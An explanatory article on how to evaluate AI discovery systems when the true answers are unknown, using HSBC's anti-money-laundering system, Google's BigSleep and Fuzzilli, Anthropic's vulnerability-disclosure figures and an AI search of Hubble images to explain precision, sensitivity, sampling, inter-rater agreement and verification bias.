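# Evaluating AI discovery systems when no ground truth exists for what they find

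## What a claim of "found more" leaves unknown

An AI discovery system searches a large collection of items for the few that have some property of interest, such as bank accounts used to launder money, security flaws in software, tumours in scans, or odd readings in scientific data. Evaluating such a system is fairly simple when somebody already has the right answers, which evaluators call the ground truth. Randall (2026), in *Can AI spot AML red flags?*, reports on a benchmark that tested 14 AI models on anti-money-laundering investigations, in which the best pass rate was 43%. Calculating a pass rate requires a marking scheme, which doesn't exist in live use. No bank has a list of all its customers who launder money, so no bank can say what share of them its system has caught.

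Organisations usually publish a comparison instead, reporting that the new system found more than the old one did. The bank HSBC has made such a claim since 2023, and its claim is a good example of what these comparisons include and omit.

### One result in several wordings

HSBC's *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime*, a page on the bank's website, reports that the bank is finding "two to four times more financial crime" than before and has "60% fewer false positive cases", meaning alerts about activity that turns out to be legitimate. The figures are for Dynamic Risk Assessment, a system HSBC developed with Google, which replaced a set of fixed rules.

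Other accounts of the same system report different quantities. In *Fighting money launderers with artificial intelligence at HSBC*, May (2023), a senior financial crime executive at the bank, writes that the system identifies two to four times as much "suspicious activity" and that the number of alerts, rather than false positives, fell by 60%. The range reflects a difference between two businesses, as identified crime doubled in commercial banking and almost quadrupled in retail banking. Google Cloud's (2023) press release launching the product for other banks reports an increase in "true positive risk", which a footnote measures by comparing the number of suspicious activity reports (SARs) HSBC filed using the new system with the number from a similar period under the rules-based system. *Supporting A.I. Adoption in Fighting Financial Crime* (2026), from Hong Kong's banking regulator, the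 HKMA, describes an unnamed global bank with a system of the same name, and refers to "suspicious activities" and false positives. *How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system*, by O’Donogue, reports that HSBC's head of financial crime risk models told a conference in 2025 that the bank had found more than twice as many SARs and was working four times faster.

Financial crime, suspicious activity and suspicious activity reports (SARs) are different things. A bank files a SAR when it knows or suspects that someone is laundering money, and the bar for suspicion is low. The National Crime Agency's *UKFIU SARs Best Practice Guidance* (2025), which British banks follow when they file, cites a court ruling that defines suspicion as a possibility "which is more than fanciful", and leaves each reporter to decide when a case meets that definition. HMRC, the UK tax authority, calls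 the threshold "very low". A SAR therefore shows that somebody at the bank had grounds for suspicion, but it doesn't prove a crime. The agency's *Suspicious Activity Reports* puts the yearly intake at more than 850,000 and warns that reporters do not routinely get updates, so the bank may never learn whether its suspicion was right. HSBC is more careful elsewhere. Its *Technology* counts nearly 137,000 SARs in 2025, filed where the bank had identified "potential financial crime".

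The difference between fewer alerts and fewer false positives matters less here. According to Google Cloud's press release, about 98% of the industry's alerts from rule-based monitoring never end in a SAR. If the old rules produced 100 alerts, about 2 would lead to SARs. If alerts then fall by 60%, to 40, while SARs double to 4, the alerts that lead nowhere fall from 98 to 36, or by 63%. If SARs quadruple to 8, the fall is 67%. When so few alerts are useful, the two measures give nearly the same percentage. The difference grows as the share of useful alerts rises, so anyone comparing two vendors' claims still has to know which measure each vendor means.

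Some claims are even less well defined. Celent's *HSBC's GSNA* (2026), an award summary for a separate HSBC system that analyses networks of customers, lists a "360% increase in detection" without defining what counts as a detection.

### The two-by-two table

A detector is anything that flags items, whether an AI system, a set of rules or a human reader. A true case is an item that has the property searched for, whether or not anyone has found it. Every claim that a detector "found more" concerns a table with four cells, and each item falls into one of them depending on whether the detector flagged it and whether it is a true case.

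| | True case | Not a true case | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | *a*: becomes a find once someone checks it | *b*: false alarm | *a* + *b*, known |
| Not flagged | *c*: missed case, **nobody observes this** | *d*: rightly left alone, **nobody observes this** | *c* + *d*, known |
| Total | *a* + *c*, unknown | *b* + *d*, unknown | *N*, known |

The basic measures are ratios of these cells:

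- Precision is the share of flagged items that are true cases, *a* / (*a* + *b*).
- Sensitivity, which computer scientists call recall, is the share of all true cases that the detector flags, *a* / (*a* + *c*).
- Specificity is the share of items without the property that the detector leaves unflagged, *d* / (*b* + *d*).
- Prevalence is the share of all items searched that are true cases, (*a* + *c*) / *N*.

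Of the four measures, only precision can be calculated from the top row alone, which covers the items investigators check. The other three need *c* or *d*. An organisation knows how many items its detector did not flag, but not how many of them belong in each of those two cells.

Even the top row depends on somebody's judgement. Evaluators treat the results of some procedure, called the reference standard, as the truth, but those results can be wrong. For HSBC's figures, the reference standard is whether the bank's own staff decided to file a SAR. Katkov (2023), in *HSBC*, a case study by the research firm Celent, reports that the new system's alerts have a higher "SAR conversion" rate. This rate is the share of alerts that end in a SAR, so it measures precision against the staff's decisions.

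Vendors do publish recall figures, but their meaning depends on who is counted in the denominator. Google Cloud's *Evaluate a model*, part of the manual for the product that HSBC uses, shows a sample result in which the model identifies 48 of the 60 customers with a risk event on record, for a recall of 0.80. Google Cloud's *Lifecycle of a risk case* explains that these records come from investigations prompted by an alert, which may end with a SAR or with the bank closing the customer's account. If an investigation ends with neither, the software treats the risk as too low to justify either step. A recall of 0.80 therefore means that the model identifies 80% of the customers the bank had already caught by some route, and launderers whom nobody investigated are missing from both the 48 and the 60.

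The model is also trained on these records, and Google Cloud's *AML AI overview* notes that the product's coverage depends on the volume and quality of the SAR and account-closure data that a bank supplies. Katkov reports that HSBC's system picked up types of crime that nobody had built a model to detect, such as the misuse of business loans. This is some evidence that the model can generalise beyond its training data, but it doesn't show how many other types of crime the system missed.

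HSBC ran into this difficulty with its supervisors. Olivier Franses, who heads financial crime detection for the bank in Asia Pacific, told Samtani (2025), in *Shedding Light on HSBC’s Use of Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring*, that it is hard to give evidence that a model covers a risk the bank has not yet seen among its customers. The bank argued that the model performed so well on known risks that it would also perform well on unseen ones. This may be true, but it is an inference from *a* to *c*, and it holds only if the undiscovered cases resemble those already found.

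### Why the number of finds can rise

A count of finds can double because detection improved. A lower threshold, a wider search, a looser definition or more checking can also double it, and each of these changes the table in a different way.

Better detection moves true cases from *c* to *a* without adding to *b*. Most readers of a headline assume that this is what happened.

A lower threshold increases both *a* and *b*. Many detectors give every item a score and flag those above a threshold, so an operator can get more finds by lowering it. In the sample figures in Google Cloud's manual, a threshold of 0.42 leads to 5,000 investigations a month and catches 48 of the 60 known customers. Lowering the threshold to 0.30 with the same model leads to 8,000 investigations and catches 51, so catching three more customers takes 3,000 more investigations a month.

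HSBC's alerts went down while its SARs went up, so a lower threshold cannot fully explain the rise in SARs. But the old rules flagged transactions, whereas the new system scores customers, so one alert about a customer may replace several about that customer's transfers. Part of the 60% fall in alerts could reflect this change, and none of the accounts quoted above reports that part separately.

A wider search enlarges *N*, or uses evidence that the old detector never used. HSBC's system looks at the people a customer exchanges money with, and the people they exchange money with in turn. Franses credits this with better detection of money mules, people who let criminals pass funds through their accounts. He also says that in the past the bank may have found some suspicious activity only through manual processes or less formal controls. If the new system now catches such activity, the monitoring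 system's count goes up even though the bank as a whole has found nothing new.

A wider search can also reach further back in time. According to Katkov, HSBC's UK operation checks 24 months of transactions every month. A new detector run on two years of history will find old cases as well as new ones, so its count will be high for a while. May's comparison allows for this by dropping the first month after launch. Whether one month is enough depends on how fast the investigators work through the backlog.

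A looser definition moves items from *b* to *a* even though the detector flags exactly the same things. Each reporter decides what counts as suspicious, so the definition can change without anyone announcing it. HSBC's investigators now see the main reasons for a customer's high score beside the alert. An alert with a good explanation may well become a SAR more readily than one without, regardless of what the customer actually did.

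More checking produces finds from flagged items that would otherwise have gone unexamined or had only a hasty look. The Tribune's *FIU sees 50% surge in suspicious transactions* (2026) reports that filings to the Bahamas' financial intelligence unit rose by half in 2025, with the rise put down to "a continued rise in reporting activity and vigilance" at financial institutions. At HSBC the checking changed along with the detector. Junior staff used to handle alerts first and pass the riskier ones up, but now every alert goes straight to a skilled investigator, who follows it from beginning to end. May adds that with fewer alerts, investigators have more time for each serious case. Both changes could raise the number of SARs even if the detector had flagged the same customers.

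Another possible explanation is that there was more crime to find. May compares the 12 months after launch with the 12 months before, adjusting for the season, but this comparison cannot separate the effect of a better detector from that of a rise in crime. The dates compared also differ across the bank, because the system went live for UK retail customers in late 2021, for UK commercial customers in early 2022, and in Mexico and Singapore later that year.

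More SARs from far fewer alerts is still good evidence that HSBC's investigators now judge a larger share of what they review to be suspicious. It is weaker evidence about the model alone, because the bank changed the unit of alerting and the investigation process at about the same time as the model.

### A constructed example with a known answer

The following example, in which the bank and all figures are invented, shows the missing cells. The bank has 100,000 accounts, of which 1,000 are true cases, a prevalence of 1%. Of these true cases, 400 are easy for any detector to spot and 600 are hard, a difference statisticians call heterogeneity. The bank runs its old set of rules and a new AI system over the same accounts in the same period.

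| | True cases flagged | Easy | Hard | False alarms | All flagged | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 230 | 200 | 30 | 2,070 | 2,300 | 10% | 23% | 97.9% |
| AI system | 500 | 320 | 180 | 750 | 1,250 | 40% | 50% | 99.2% |

A press release could correctly say that the AI finds 2.2 times as many cases (500 against 230) with 64% fewer false alarms (750 against 2,070). It could also correctly make the more modest claim of 46% fewer alerts (1,250 against 2,300). The two percentages differ noticeably because the AI's precision is high. Both versions omit that the AI misses half of all the true cases.

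Setting the two detectors against each other gives a finer picture.

| Flagged by | True cases | Other accounts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 169 | 150 | 319 |
| Old rules only | 61 | 1,920 | 1,981 |
| AI only | 331 | 600 | 931 |
| Neither | 439 | 96,330 | 96,769 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Suppose the bank's investigators check every flagged account and never make a mistake. They can then fill in the first three rows, but for the fourth they know only the total, 96,769. They have found 561 true cases, and from the counts alone, the total number of true cases could be anywhere from 561 to 97,330. The AI's sensitivity would be 89% if that number were 561 and 10% if it were 5,000, but the headline would be the same in either case.

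Specificity, by contrast, hardly depends on the total number of true cases. The AI's specificity would be 99.2% whether there were 561 true cases or 5,000, because true cases are too few to change the denominator of nearly 100,000 by much. This makes specificity easy to estimate when cases are rare, but not very informative. Still, even the small rise from 97.9% to 99.2% spares the investigators 1,320 false alarms.

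The table also shows that the old rules catch 61 true cases that the AI misses, so a bank that switches the rules off loses those cases even though its total goes up. The cases that neither detector flagged also differ from the rest. Only 40 of those 439 cases (9%) are easy, compared with 360 of the 561 (64%) that at least one detector flagged. At this bank, it would be badly wrong to infer good performance on unknown cases from good performance on known ones, which is the kind of argument HSBC made to its regulators.

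Among the 400 easy true cases, the rules flag 50% and the AI flags 80%. The two verdicts are independent within that group, so both detectors flag 0.5 × 0.8 × 400 = 160 cases. Among the 600 hard true cases, the rates are 5% and 30%, and the verdicts are again independent, so both flag 0.05 × 0.3 × 600 = 9. The detectors also share 150 false alarms. They would share only about 16 if their errors were independent, but some innocent accounts, such as that of a market trader who banks a lot of cash, have unusual activity that triggers both.

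### Three separate questions

"Found more" tends to run together three questions that call for different evidence.

One unknown is whether the finds are real, which concerns the top row of the two-by-two table. Investigators can settle this by checking the flagged accounts, provided that they agree beforehand on what counts as a true case and that their checks are sound. At the invented bank, they would sort the 3,231 flagged accounts into 561 true cases and 2,670 false alarms.

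The two systems' sensitivities can be compared without knowing the total *T*, because *T* cancels out of their ratio, (500 / *T*) / (230 / *T*), leaving 2.2. For the comparison to be fair, both systems must search the same accounts over the same period, and equally strict investigators must check the results. HSBC's published before-and-after figures do not meet this condition. The bank's internal tests may come closer, since Katkov reports that the new model has to outperform the incumbent system in operational testing before it goes live in any new country. A related measure is uplift, the change in performance that results from access to an AI system, which depends on the people who use the system as well as the system itself.

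Checking every flagged account would not show how many cases remain undetected, and neither would the ratio of 2.2. The 439 missed cases are among the 96,769 accounts that nobody has had a reason to open, about one in every 220. To learn anything about how many cases were missed, the bank must either examine some of those accounts or make assumptions about how its detectors miss cases.

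## Deciding what counts as a find and checking the finds

Two evaluators can check every item a system flagged and still reach different totals if they count different things. In a recent comparison of two systems at Google, the lead changed twice as the counting rule became stricter.

### Three counts from one bug tracker

Groß (2026), in *Fuzzers vs. AI*, compared two systems that look for security flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Fuzzilli is a fuzzer, a program that generates huge numbers of test inputs and watches for crashes. BigSleep uses a large language model to read new code and write a test case for any bug it finds. Both systems automatically send their reports to Chrome's bug tracker. Groß, who works on Google's Project Zero security team, counted the reports from April to September 2026.

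| What counts | BigSleep | Fuzzilli | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any bug report | 441 | 316 | BigSleep, by 40% |
| Reports labelled as vulnerabilities | 95 | 178 | Fuzzilli, by 87% |
| Actionable vulnerabilities | 45 | 37 | BigSleep, by 22% |

The first row includes every kind of bug. In its early months, BigSleep found many configuration and integration problems. For example, a mechanism for blocking unsafe settings did not yet work properly. These problems were legitimate bugs but had little effect on security. Counting only reports labelled as vulnerabilities removes 346 of BigSleep's reports and 138 of Fuzzilli's.

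The second row still includes duplicates and reports that needed no action. Groß gives the example of a Fuzzilli report from 11 May. The software that files the reports assigned it to an engineer, then closed it later the same day, before any developer had touched it, because the test case no longer caused a crash. It most likely duplicated another report whose crash looked slightly different, and when developers fixed that bug, both test cases stopped causing crashes. If so, counting both reports would credit Fuzzilli with two vulnerabilities instead of one.

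For the third row, Groß therefore counted only "actionable" vulnerabilities, meaning those that nobody had marked as duplicates or intended behaviour and for which at least one code fix referred to the report. About 47% of BigSleep's vulnerability reports pass this test, compared with 21% of Fuzzilli's.

The strictest rule has drawbacks too. It leaves out any real flaw that developers had not yet fixed when Groß counted. It can also favour the faster system, because when both systems report the same bug, the later report may be marked as a duplicate. Fuzzilli usually starts testing new code within a few hours, while BigSleep runs once a day. The final lead is small, and Groß reasonably calls the result roughly a tie. If each of the 82 actionable vulnerabilities had been equally likely to come from either system, a gap of eight or more would occur about 44% of the time.

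### Choosing the unit and merging duplicates

A fuzzer can trigger the same defect thousands of times, so fuzzing researchers have long needed rules for merging duplicates. *Robustness-Aware Evaluation and Enhancement of Mutation-Based Fuzzing for Bug Discovery* (2026) follows a common rule and counts distinct crash signatures, each combining the error type with the stack trace, the list of functions that were running when the program crashed.

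Signatures give only a rough count of bugs. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) examines a version called the stack hash, which compares only the most recent functions on the list, often three to five of them. If two crashes come from the same faulty function but different parts of the program called it, comparing three functions may count them as one bug, while comparing five may include the different callers and count them as two. In a test on a program called cxxfilt, the crashes from one bug produced 362 different stack hashes. For another bug, a single hash correctly covered all 568 crashing inputs.

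*FirmReBugger* (2026) warns of the opposite error, in which such rules can merge separate bugs into one, so that testers overlook a vulnerability. Either error can bias a comparison between a fuzzer and an AI system. If the fuzzer saves hundreds of crashes per bug and the AI system writes one test case, a rule that splits bugs too readily will inflate the fuzzer's count much more than the AI system's.

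Evaluators can also count finds by public vulnerability records, which can give very different totals. In April 2026 Mozilla announced that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities identified by Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic. SecurityWeek's *Claude Mythos Finds 271 Firefox Vulnerabilities* points out that the release addressed just over 40 CVEs, the numbered records in a public catalogue of vulnerabilities, and that only three of them credited Claude. It suggests that many of the 271 were minor. Grouping may also explain part of the gap, because flyingpenguin's *Mythos Mystery in Mozilla Numbers* (2026) notes that three of the 41 CVE entries in Mozilla's advisory each combine several memory-safety bugs. The figures 271, 41 and 3 may therefore all be correct, because they count different things.

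Banks have the same choice to make, since they can count transactions, customers or whole criminal networks.

### Choosing the severity threshold

Evaluators must also decide how serious a flaw has to be before it counts. In November 2026 Anthropic's scanning service for open-source software sent 45 vulnerability reports to the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data over the internet. According to *curl on OSS-Scanner*, a blog post by one of the maintainers on daniel.haxx.se, the team accepted 5 as vulnerabilities, classed 36 as ordinary bugs and decided that 3 were not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it described.

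The service's precision on these reports was therefore 11% if only vulnerabilities count as finds, and 91% if any genuine bug counts. curl's maintainers had also raised the threshold for a low-severity vulnerability, so the same 45 reports might have scored better under the older standard.

Raters can also disagree about how severe a flaw is. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at vulnerabilities in Anthropic's public records that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, but the maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. Garrity's company sells vulnerability data, and flaws with a maintainer's rating may not be typical of the rest. Still, the gap is large enough that systems being compared should never rate their own finds.

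### Checking a blinded random sample

An evaluator who chooses the counting rule after seeing the results can, even in good faith, settle on the one that makes a favoured system look best. Groß avoided this problem by publishing all three counts. An evaluator who wants a single headline figure should make the choices in advance and then check the finds as follows:

1. Write down what one find is, how to recognise duplicates, and the lowest severity that counts.
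2. Merge duplicates, both within each system's output and between the two systems, while keeping a record of which system flagged each item.
3. Draw a random sample from each system's merged list.
4. Mix the samples together, remove anything that shows where an item came from, and give them to at least two judges who work separately.
5. Report how often the judges agreed, and how the evaluator settled the cases where they did not.

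Merging entries for the same bug has to come before sampling. Otherwise, a bug with 362 entries on the list is 362 times as likely to be drawn as a bug with one entry, and the sample will consist mostly of the bugs that cause crashes most often.

When there are too many findings to check, evaluators can check a random sample to estimate how many are genuine. In *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (Neef, Jungnickel and colleagues, 2026), six AI models searched four add-ons for the website software WordPress, using five prompts and running each combination three times. The resulting 360 reports contained more than 1,600 findings. The researchers did not have the capacity to check them all, so they checked only whether each report contained the one vulnerability already known in that add-on, and could not say how many of the other findings were genuine. Checking 100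 findings at random would have given a usable estimate with about a sixteenth of the work. They would have needed to merge duplicates first, because the models searched each add-on 90 times in total and could have reported the same flaw every time.

Blinding matters because judges may be more lenient, or more suspicious, when they know that an AI system flagged an item. HSBC's investigators are not blinded, because they see the model's reasons beside each alert. Even without being told, judges can often recognise reports from AI systems, which the curl maintainer complains are excessively long. One remedy is to have an assistant rewrite every report in the same short form, giving only the affected code, the input and what happens when the program runs.

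Agreement between judges shows whether the definition of a find is clear enough for different people to apply it in the same way. Suppose two judges each examine the same 100 flagged items. Both confirm 78 and both reject 10, and they disagree about 12, with each judge confirming 6 that the other rejects. They agree on 88% of the items, but much of that agreement could be due to chance, because each judge confirms 84% of what they see. Two judges who confirmed items at random at that rate would agree on 0.84² + 0.16² = 73% of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

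κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.88 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.73) ≈ 0.55

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce. A value of 0.55 suggests the judges may need a clearer definition of a find. Kappa is not very informative unless the judges work separately. In the WordPress study, two of the researchers reviewed the reports together and disagreed in fewer than five cases. They were also comparing findings with a published answer, which is easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar flaw is real.

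### How precise the estimate is

Suppose a third judge, also blinded, confirms 5 of the 12 disputed items. The final result is that 83 of the 100 sampled items are finds, so the estimated precision is 83%. Another random sample from the same list would probably give a slightly different figure. A confidence interval shows how much of this variation to expect. The Wilson interval is a good choice for a proportion, because it works reasonably well even with small samples and proportions close to 0% or 100%. With *p* as the proportion confirmed, *n* as the sample size and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its limits are:

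[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

If 83 of 100 sampled items are confirmed, the interval is 74% to 89%. If the system flagged 2,000 items in total, the evaluator can estimate that about 1,490 to 1,780 of them are finds. A sample four times as large would roughly halve the width of the interval, so 332 confirmed out of 400 would give 79% to 86%.

The same method works at the invented bank, where the AI system's true precision is 40% and the old rules' is 10%. Suppose investigators check 100 accounts flagged by each system and confirm the expected number, 40 for the AI system and 10 for the old rules.

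| | Accounts flagged | Confirmed in sample | 95% interval for precision | Estimated true cases flagged | Actual true cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 2,300 | 10 of 100 | 6% to 17% | 127 to 401 | 230 |
| AI system | 1,250 | 40 of 100 | 31% to 50% | 387 to 622 | 500 |

The investigators estimate both systems' precision by checking at most 200 accounts instead of all 3,231. But the estimated numbers of true cases are rough, and the intervals account only for sampling error, not for mistakes by the judges.

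### Anthropic's disclosure figures

A large number of checked finds cannot make up for a sample that is not random. Anthropic has been using its models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities, and the company reports its progress on a public dashboard. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
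| Confirmed as valid by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to software maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94.2% of the 6,376 findings they reviewed. If those were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would be 93.6% to 94.8%. But Anthropic prioritises findings that seem high or critical in severity, so the reviewed findings may differ from the 31,590 unreviewed ones. If the same share of the unreviewed findings is valid, the total number of valid findings is about 35,800. If only half of the unreviewed findings are valid, the total is about 21,800.

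The definition of a valid finding is also fairly broad. It includes bugs that someone had already reported and real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. Groß's rule for actionable vulnerabilities would exclude both, so Anthropic's 94.2% is not comparable with BigSleep's 47%.

Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reported findings (63%) straight to maintainers without an independent check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for unchecked findings, so the reported findings are not a subset of the 6,009 confirmed ones. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), three of the totals were lower in November than in October because the company discovered that many reported findings duplicated its other findings, and because it stopped counting some that it withdrew.

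Patches are stronger evidence that a flaw mattered, but they take time. In May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported vulnerabilities (6%), according to dashboard text quoted in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). By November the share had doubled to 12%. The rate is low partly because maintainers are busy, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down. The patch count therefore probably understates how many reported findings are real, while the candidate count may overstate how many real flaws the models have found.

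Checking severity reduces the count further. Anthropic's May 2026 update, *Project Glasswing*, reports that the model rated 6,202 of its first 23,019 candidates as high or critical. Reviewers had assessed 1,752 of these and found 1,587 (90.6%) valid, but only 1,094 (62.4%) both valid and of high or critical severity. Anthropic applied the 62.4% to all 6,202 and estimated that the model had found nearly 3,900 such vulnerabilities. This is much better than quoting the model's own ratings, but it assumes that the 1,752 assessed candidates are typical of the rest.

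### New finds and real finds

Scientific searches add another complication because researchers usually want finds that nobody has reported before. In *Identifying astrophysical anomalies in 99.6 million source cutouts*, O'Ryan and Gómez (2025) used an AI system called AnomalyMatch to search the Hubble Space Telescope's archive for unusual objects, such as merging galaxies. The system scored 99.6 million small images, and the researchers took the 5,000 with the highest scores. Many showed the same object as another image, because the catalogue behind the images often splits one galaxy into several entries. The researchers combined entries that were very close together in the sky, which left 1,339 objects.

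O'Ryan then classified them by eye, with help from the published literature. He judged that 163 were ordinary and the other 1,176 were anomalies, a precision of 88%. He was the only classifier, had helped develop the system, and knew that every object had a high score. The test would have been stronger with a second, blinded astronomer and some randomly chosen low-scoring images.

To find out which objects were new, the researchers looked up each one in SIMBAD, a database of astronomical objects. In the preprint of their paper, O'Ryan and Gómez explain that they checked whether any source within 3 arcseconds of the object's position, a tiny distance on the sky, appeared in published work. The published paper gives 811 objects with no such record. Adding up its breakdown by type gives slightly different totals, but allows a comparison of anomalies with ordinary objects:

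| O'Ryan's verdict | In the literature | Not in the literature | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly | 424 | 749 | 1,173 |
| Ordinary object | 60 | 103 | 163 |
| Total | 484 | 852 | 1,336 |

About 64% of the anomalies and 63% of the ordinary objects were absent from the literature, so being new was no evidence in this search that an object was a real anomaly. An object can also appear in the literature without anyone noticing that it is unusual, so the 749 may leave out some genuine discoveries.

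ESA/Hubble's press release, *Researchers discover hundreds of cosmic anomalies with help from AI* (2026), blurred this distinction. It announced more than 1,300 "true anomalies", more than 800 of them new to the literature, but both figures include ordinary objects. Excluding those leaves 1,176 anomalies, of which between 700 and 750 are new, depending on which of the paper's totals one uses.

Not all of the 1,176 anomalies are confirmed. The 86 new gravitational lenses, in which one galaxy's gravity bends the light of another behind it, are only candidates, because a spiral arm can look much like a lens in a small image. Astronomers would need further observations or detailed modelling to confirm them. The anomalies also include 43 objects that O'Ryan could not classify, some of which may not be galaxies.

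The researchers did not estimate how many anomalies are among the tens of millions of images ranked below the top 5,000. They acknowledge that AnomalyMatch would probably miss anomalies whose shapes are fundamentally different from those in its training set.

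## Comparing systems and sampling what they passed over

An evaluator who has checked only flagged items can tell which of two systems finds more of the true cases, and by what factor. To tell what share of the true cases either system finds, the evaluator must also check some items that neither system flagged.

### Ratios that need no total

Suppose two detectors search the same *N* items, of which an unknown number *T* are true cases, and investigators check everything that either detector flags. Because *T* cancels, the ratio of their sensitivities is simply the ratio of their finds, which at the invented bank is 500 / 230 = 2.17. The unknown also cancels when the evaluator compares false-alarm rates. A detector's false-alarm rate is the share of items without the property that it flags, or its number of false alarms divided by *N* − *T*:

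relative false-alarm rate = (750 / (*N* − *T*)) / (2,070 / (*N* − *T*)) = 750 / 2,070 = 0.36

Both answers are correct. The true sensitivities are 50% and 23%, and the true false-alarm rates are 0.76% and 2.09%.

The method comes from medical screening. Schatzkin and colleagues published it in 1987, and Pepe and Alonzo developed it further in 2001. It suits screening because the definitive test is often invasive and costly, so doctors rarely give it to people who screen negative (van de Ven, Bassi and Berkhof, 2021, *Comparing the sensitivities of two screening tests*).

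The ratio's margin of error depends on how many true cases only one of the detectors found. At the bank, the AI system found 331 that the rules missed, and the rules found 61 that the AI system missed. The standard error of the logarithm of the ratio is √((331 + 61) / (500 × 230)) = 0.058, which gives a 95% interval of 1.94 to 2.44 for the ratio. If investigators instead check a random 100 of the accounts each system flagged and confirm 40 and 10, they get the same ratio of 2.17, but the interval widens to about 1.2 to 4.1.

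A bank deciding whether to keep the old rules running beside the AI system needs to know how many false alarms the rules add for each extra case they find. Here they add 61 cases and 1,920 false alarms, or about 31 false alarms per extra case. This ratio also doesn't depend on *T*. *Comparing dichotomous screening tests* (Chock, Irwig and colleagues, 1997) uses this kind of ratio for studies in which nobody checks whether people who test negative on both tests have the condition.

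### When the ratio goes wrong

The unknown total cancels only if it is the same for both detectors. If they search different populations, the ratio of finds is the relative sensitivity multiplied by the ratio of true cases in the two populations. Suppose the bank runs the AI system in a region with 1,000 true cases and the rules in a region of the same size with 500. The AI system finds 500 and the rules find 115, so the ratio of finds is 4.3, twice the true relative sensitivity.

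Randomly assigning people or accounts to the two systems should prevent this, but people can drop out. Van de Ven and colleagues discuss a cervical screening trial that compared samples women took themselves with samples taken by a health worker. The trial used a design from Alonzo and Kittelson's *A Novel Design for Estimating Relative Accuracy of Screening Tests* (2006). Each participant takes one test first, and only those who test positive take the other. More women withdrew from the group that had to see a health worker first. Women who avoid screening tend to have a higher risk of disease, so the women who stayed in that group may have been healthier than those in the other group.

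Their remedy is to use only the confirmed cases and measure what share of each test's finds the other test also catches. At the bank with two regions, the AI system would flag about 73.5% of the cases the rules found, and the rules would flag 33.8% of the cases the AI system found. Dividing the first share by the second gives 2.17 again. The method works because each share is the probability that both systems flag a true case, divided by the sensitivity of the system that found the cases. Dividing the shares cancels that probability and leaves the ratio of the sensitivities. The number of true cases in each region no longer matters, but the mix of easy and hard cases must still be the same.

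A bank that has replaced one system with another could do this with archived data, by running the old rules on the new system's finds and the new system on the old rules' finds. This would usefully supplement a before-and-after comparison like HSBC's, because a rise in crime between the two periods would not distort the ratio.

Uneven checking is harder to correct. If investigators recognise every true case among the AI system's alerts but only 80% of those among the old rules' alerts, they count 500 finds against 184, and the ratio rises from 2.17 to 2.7. This error can't be detected from the counts, but blinding investigators to which system raised each alert guards against it.

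Even a perfect ratio leaves each system's own sensitivity unknown.

### Verification bias

Sensitivity calculated from whatever items somebody happened to check is usually far too high, because people check flagged items much more often than unflagged ones. Medical statisticians call this error verification bias.

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a hypothetical example in which 500 patients have a scan for cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy for patients with abnormal scans, and some of the others have one anyway.

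| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Cancers expected if everyone had a biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan picked up 50 of 55 cancers, an apparent sensitivity of 91%. But three-quarters of the patients with abnormal scans had a biopsy, compared with a tenth of those with normal scans, so the 5 missed cancers stand for about 50. The correction, which Begg and Greenes proposed in 1983, scales each group up to its full size:

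sensitivity = *F p* / (*F p* + *U q*)

Here *F* and *U* are the numbers of flagged and unflagged items, *p* is the share of checked flagged items that are true cases, and *q* is the same share for checked unflagged items. In the example, the correction lowers sensitivity to 67 / (67 + 50), or 57%, and raises specificity from 58% to 91%.

The correction is valid if, among items with the same result, the decision to check an item did not depend on whether it was a true case. Statisticians call this "missing at random", which Alonzo defines as verification that depends only on observed data. In the scan example, some of the 40 patients who had a biopsy after a normal scan may have had it because of worrying symptoms. If so, cancer is probably less common among the other 360, and the scan's true sensitivity is higher than 57%.

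*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) extends the correction to three screening tests for prostate cancer and shows how little evidence it can rest on. Of the 403 men analysed, 221 were negative on all three tests, and only one of them had a biopsy. He was not typical of the group, because he had the biopsy after a computer system reading his MRI scan marked a suspicious area. Applied directly, the formula could only estimate that none or all of the other 220 men had cancer, depending on his result. Day and colleagues repeat an older recommendation to verify a random share of the people who test negative.

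Many statistical methods offer an alternative to checking a random sample of what the systems passed over. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, found 51 methods for studies in which only some participants receive the definitive test, and 48 of them do not verify the remaining participants. Those 48 methods must rely on an assumption about the people nobody checked, whereas checking a random sample of those people replaces much of that assumption with data.

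### Selective labels in machine learning

Machine-learning researchers call a closely related difficulty the selective labels problem, after a paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues, *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A label is the recorded outcome used to train and score a model. Labels are selective when they exist only because of an earlier human decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives bail as one example, since nobody can observe what a defendant jailed before trial would have done if released.

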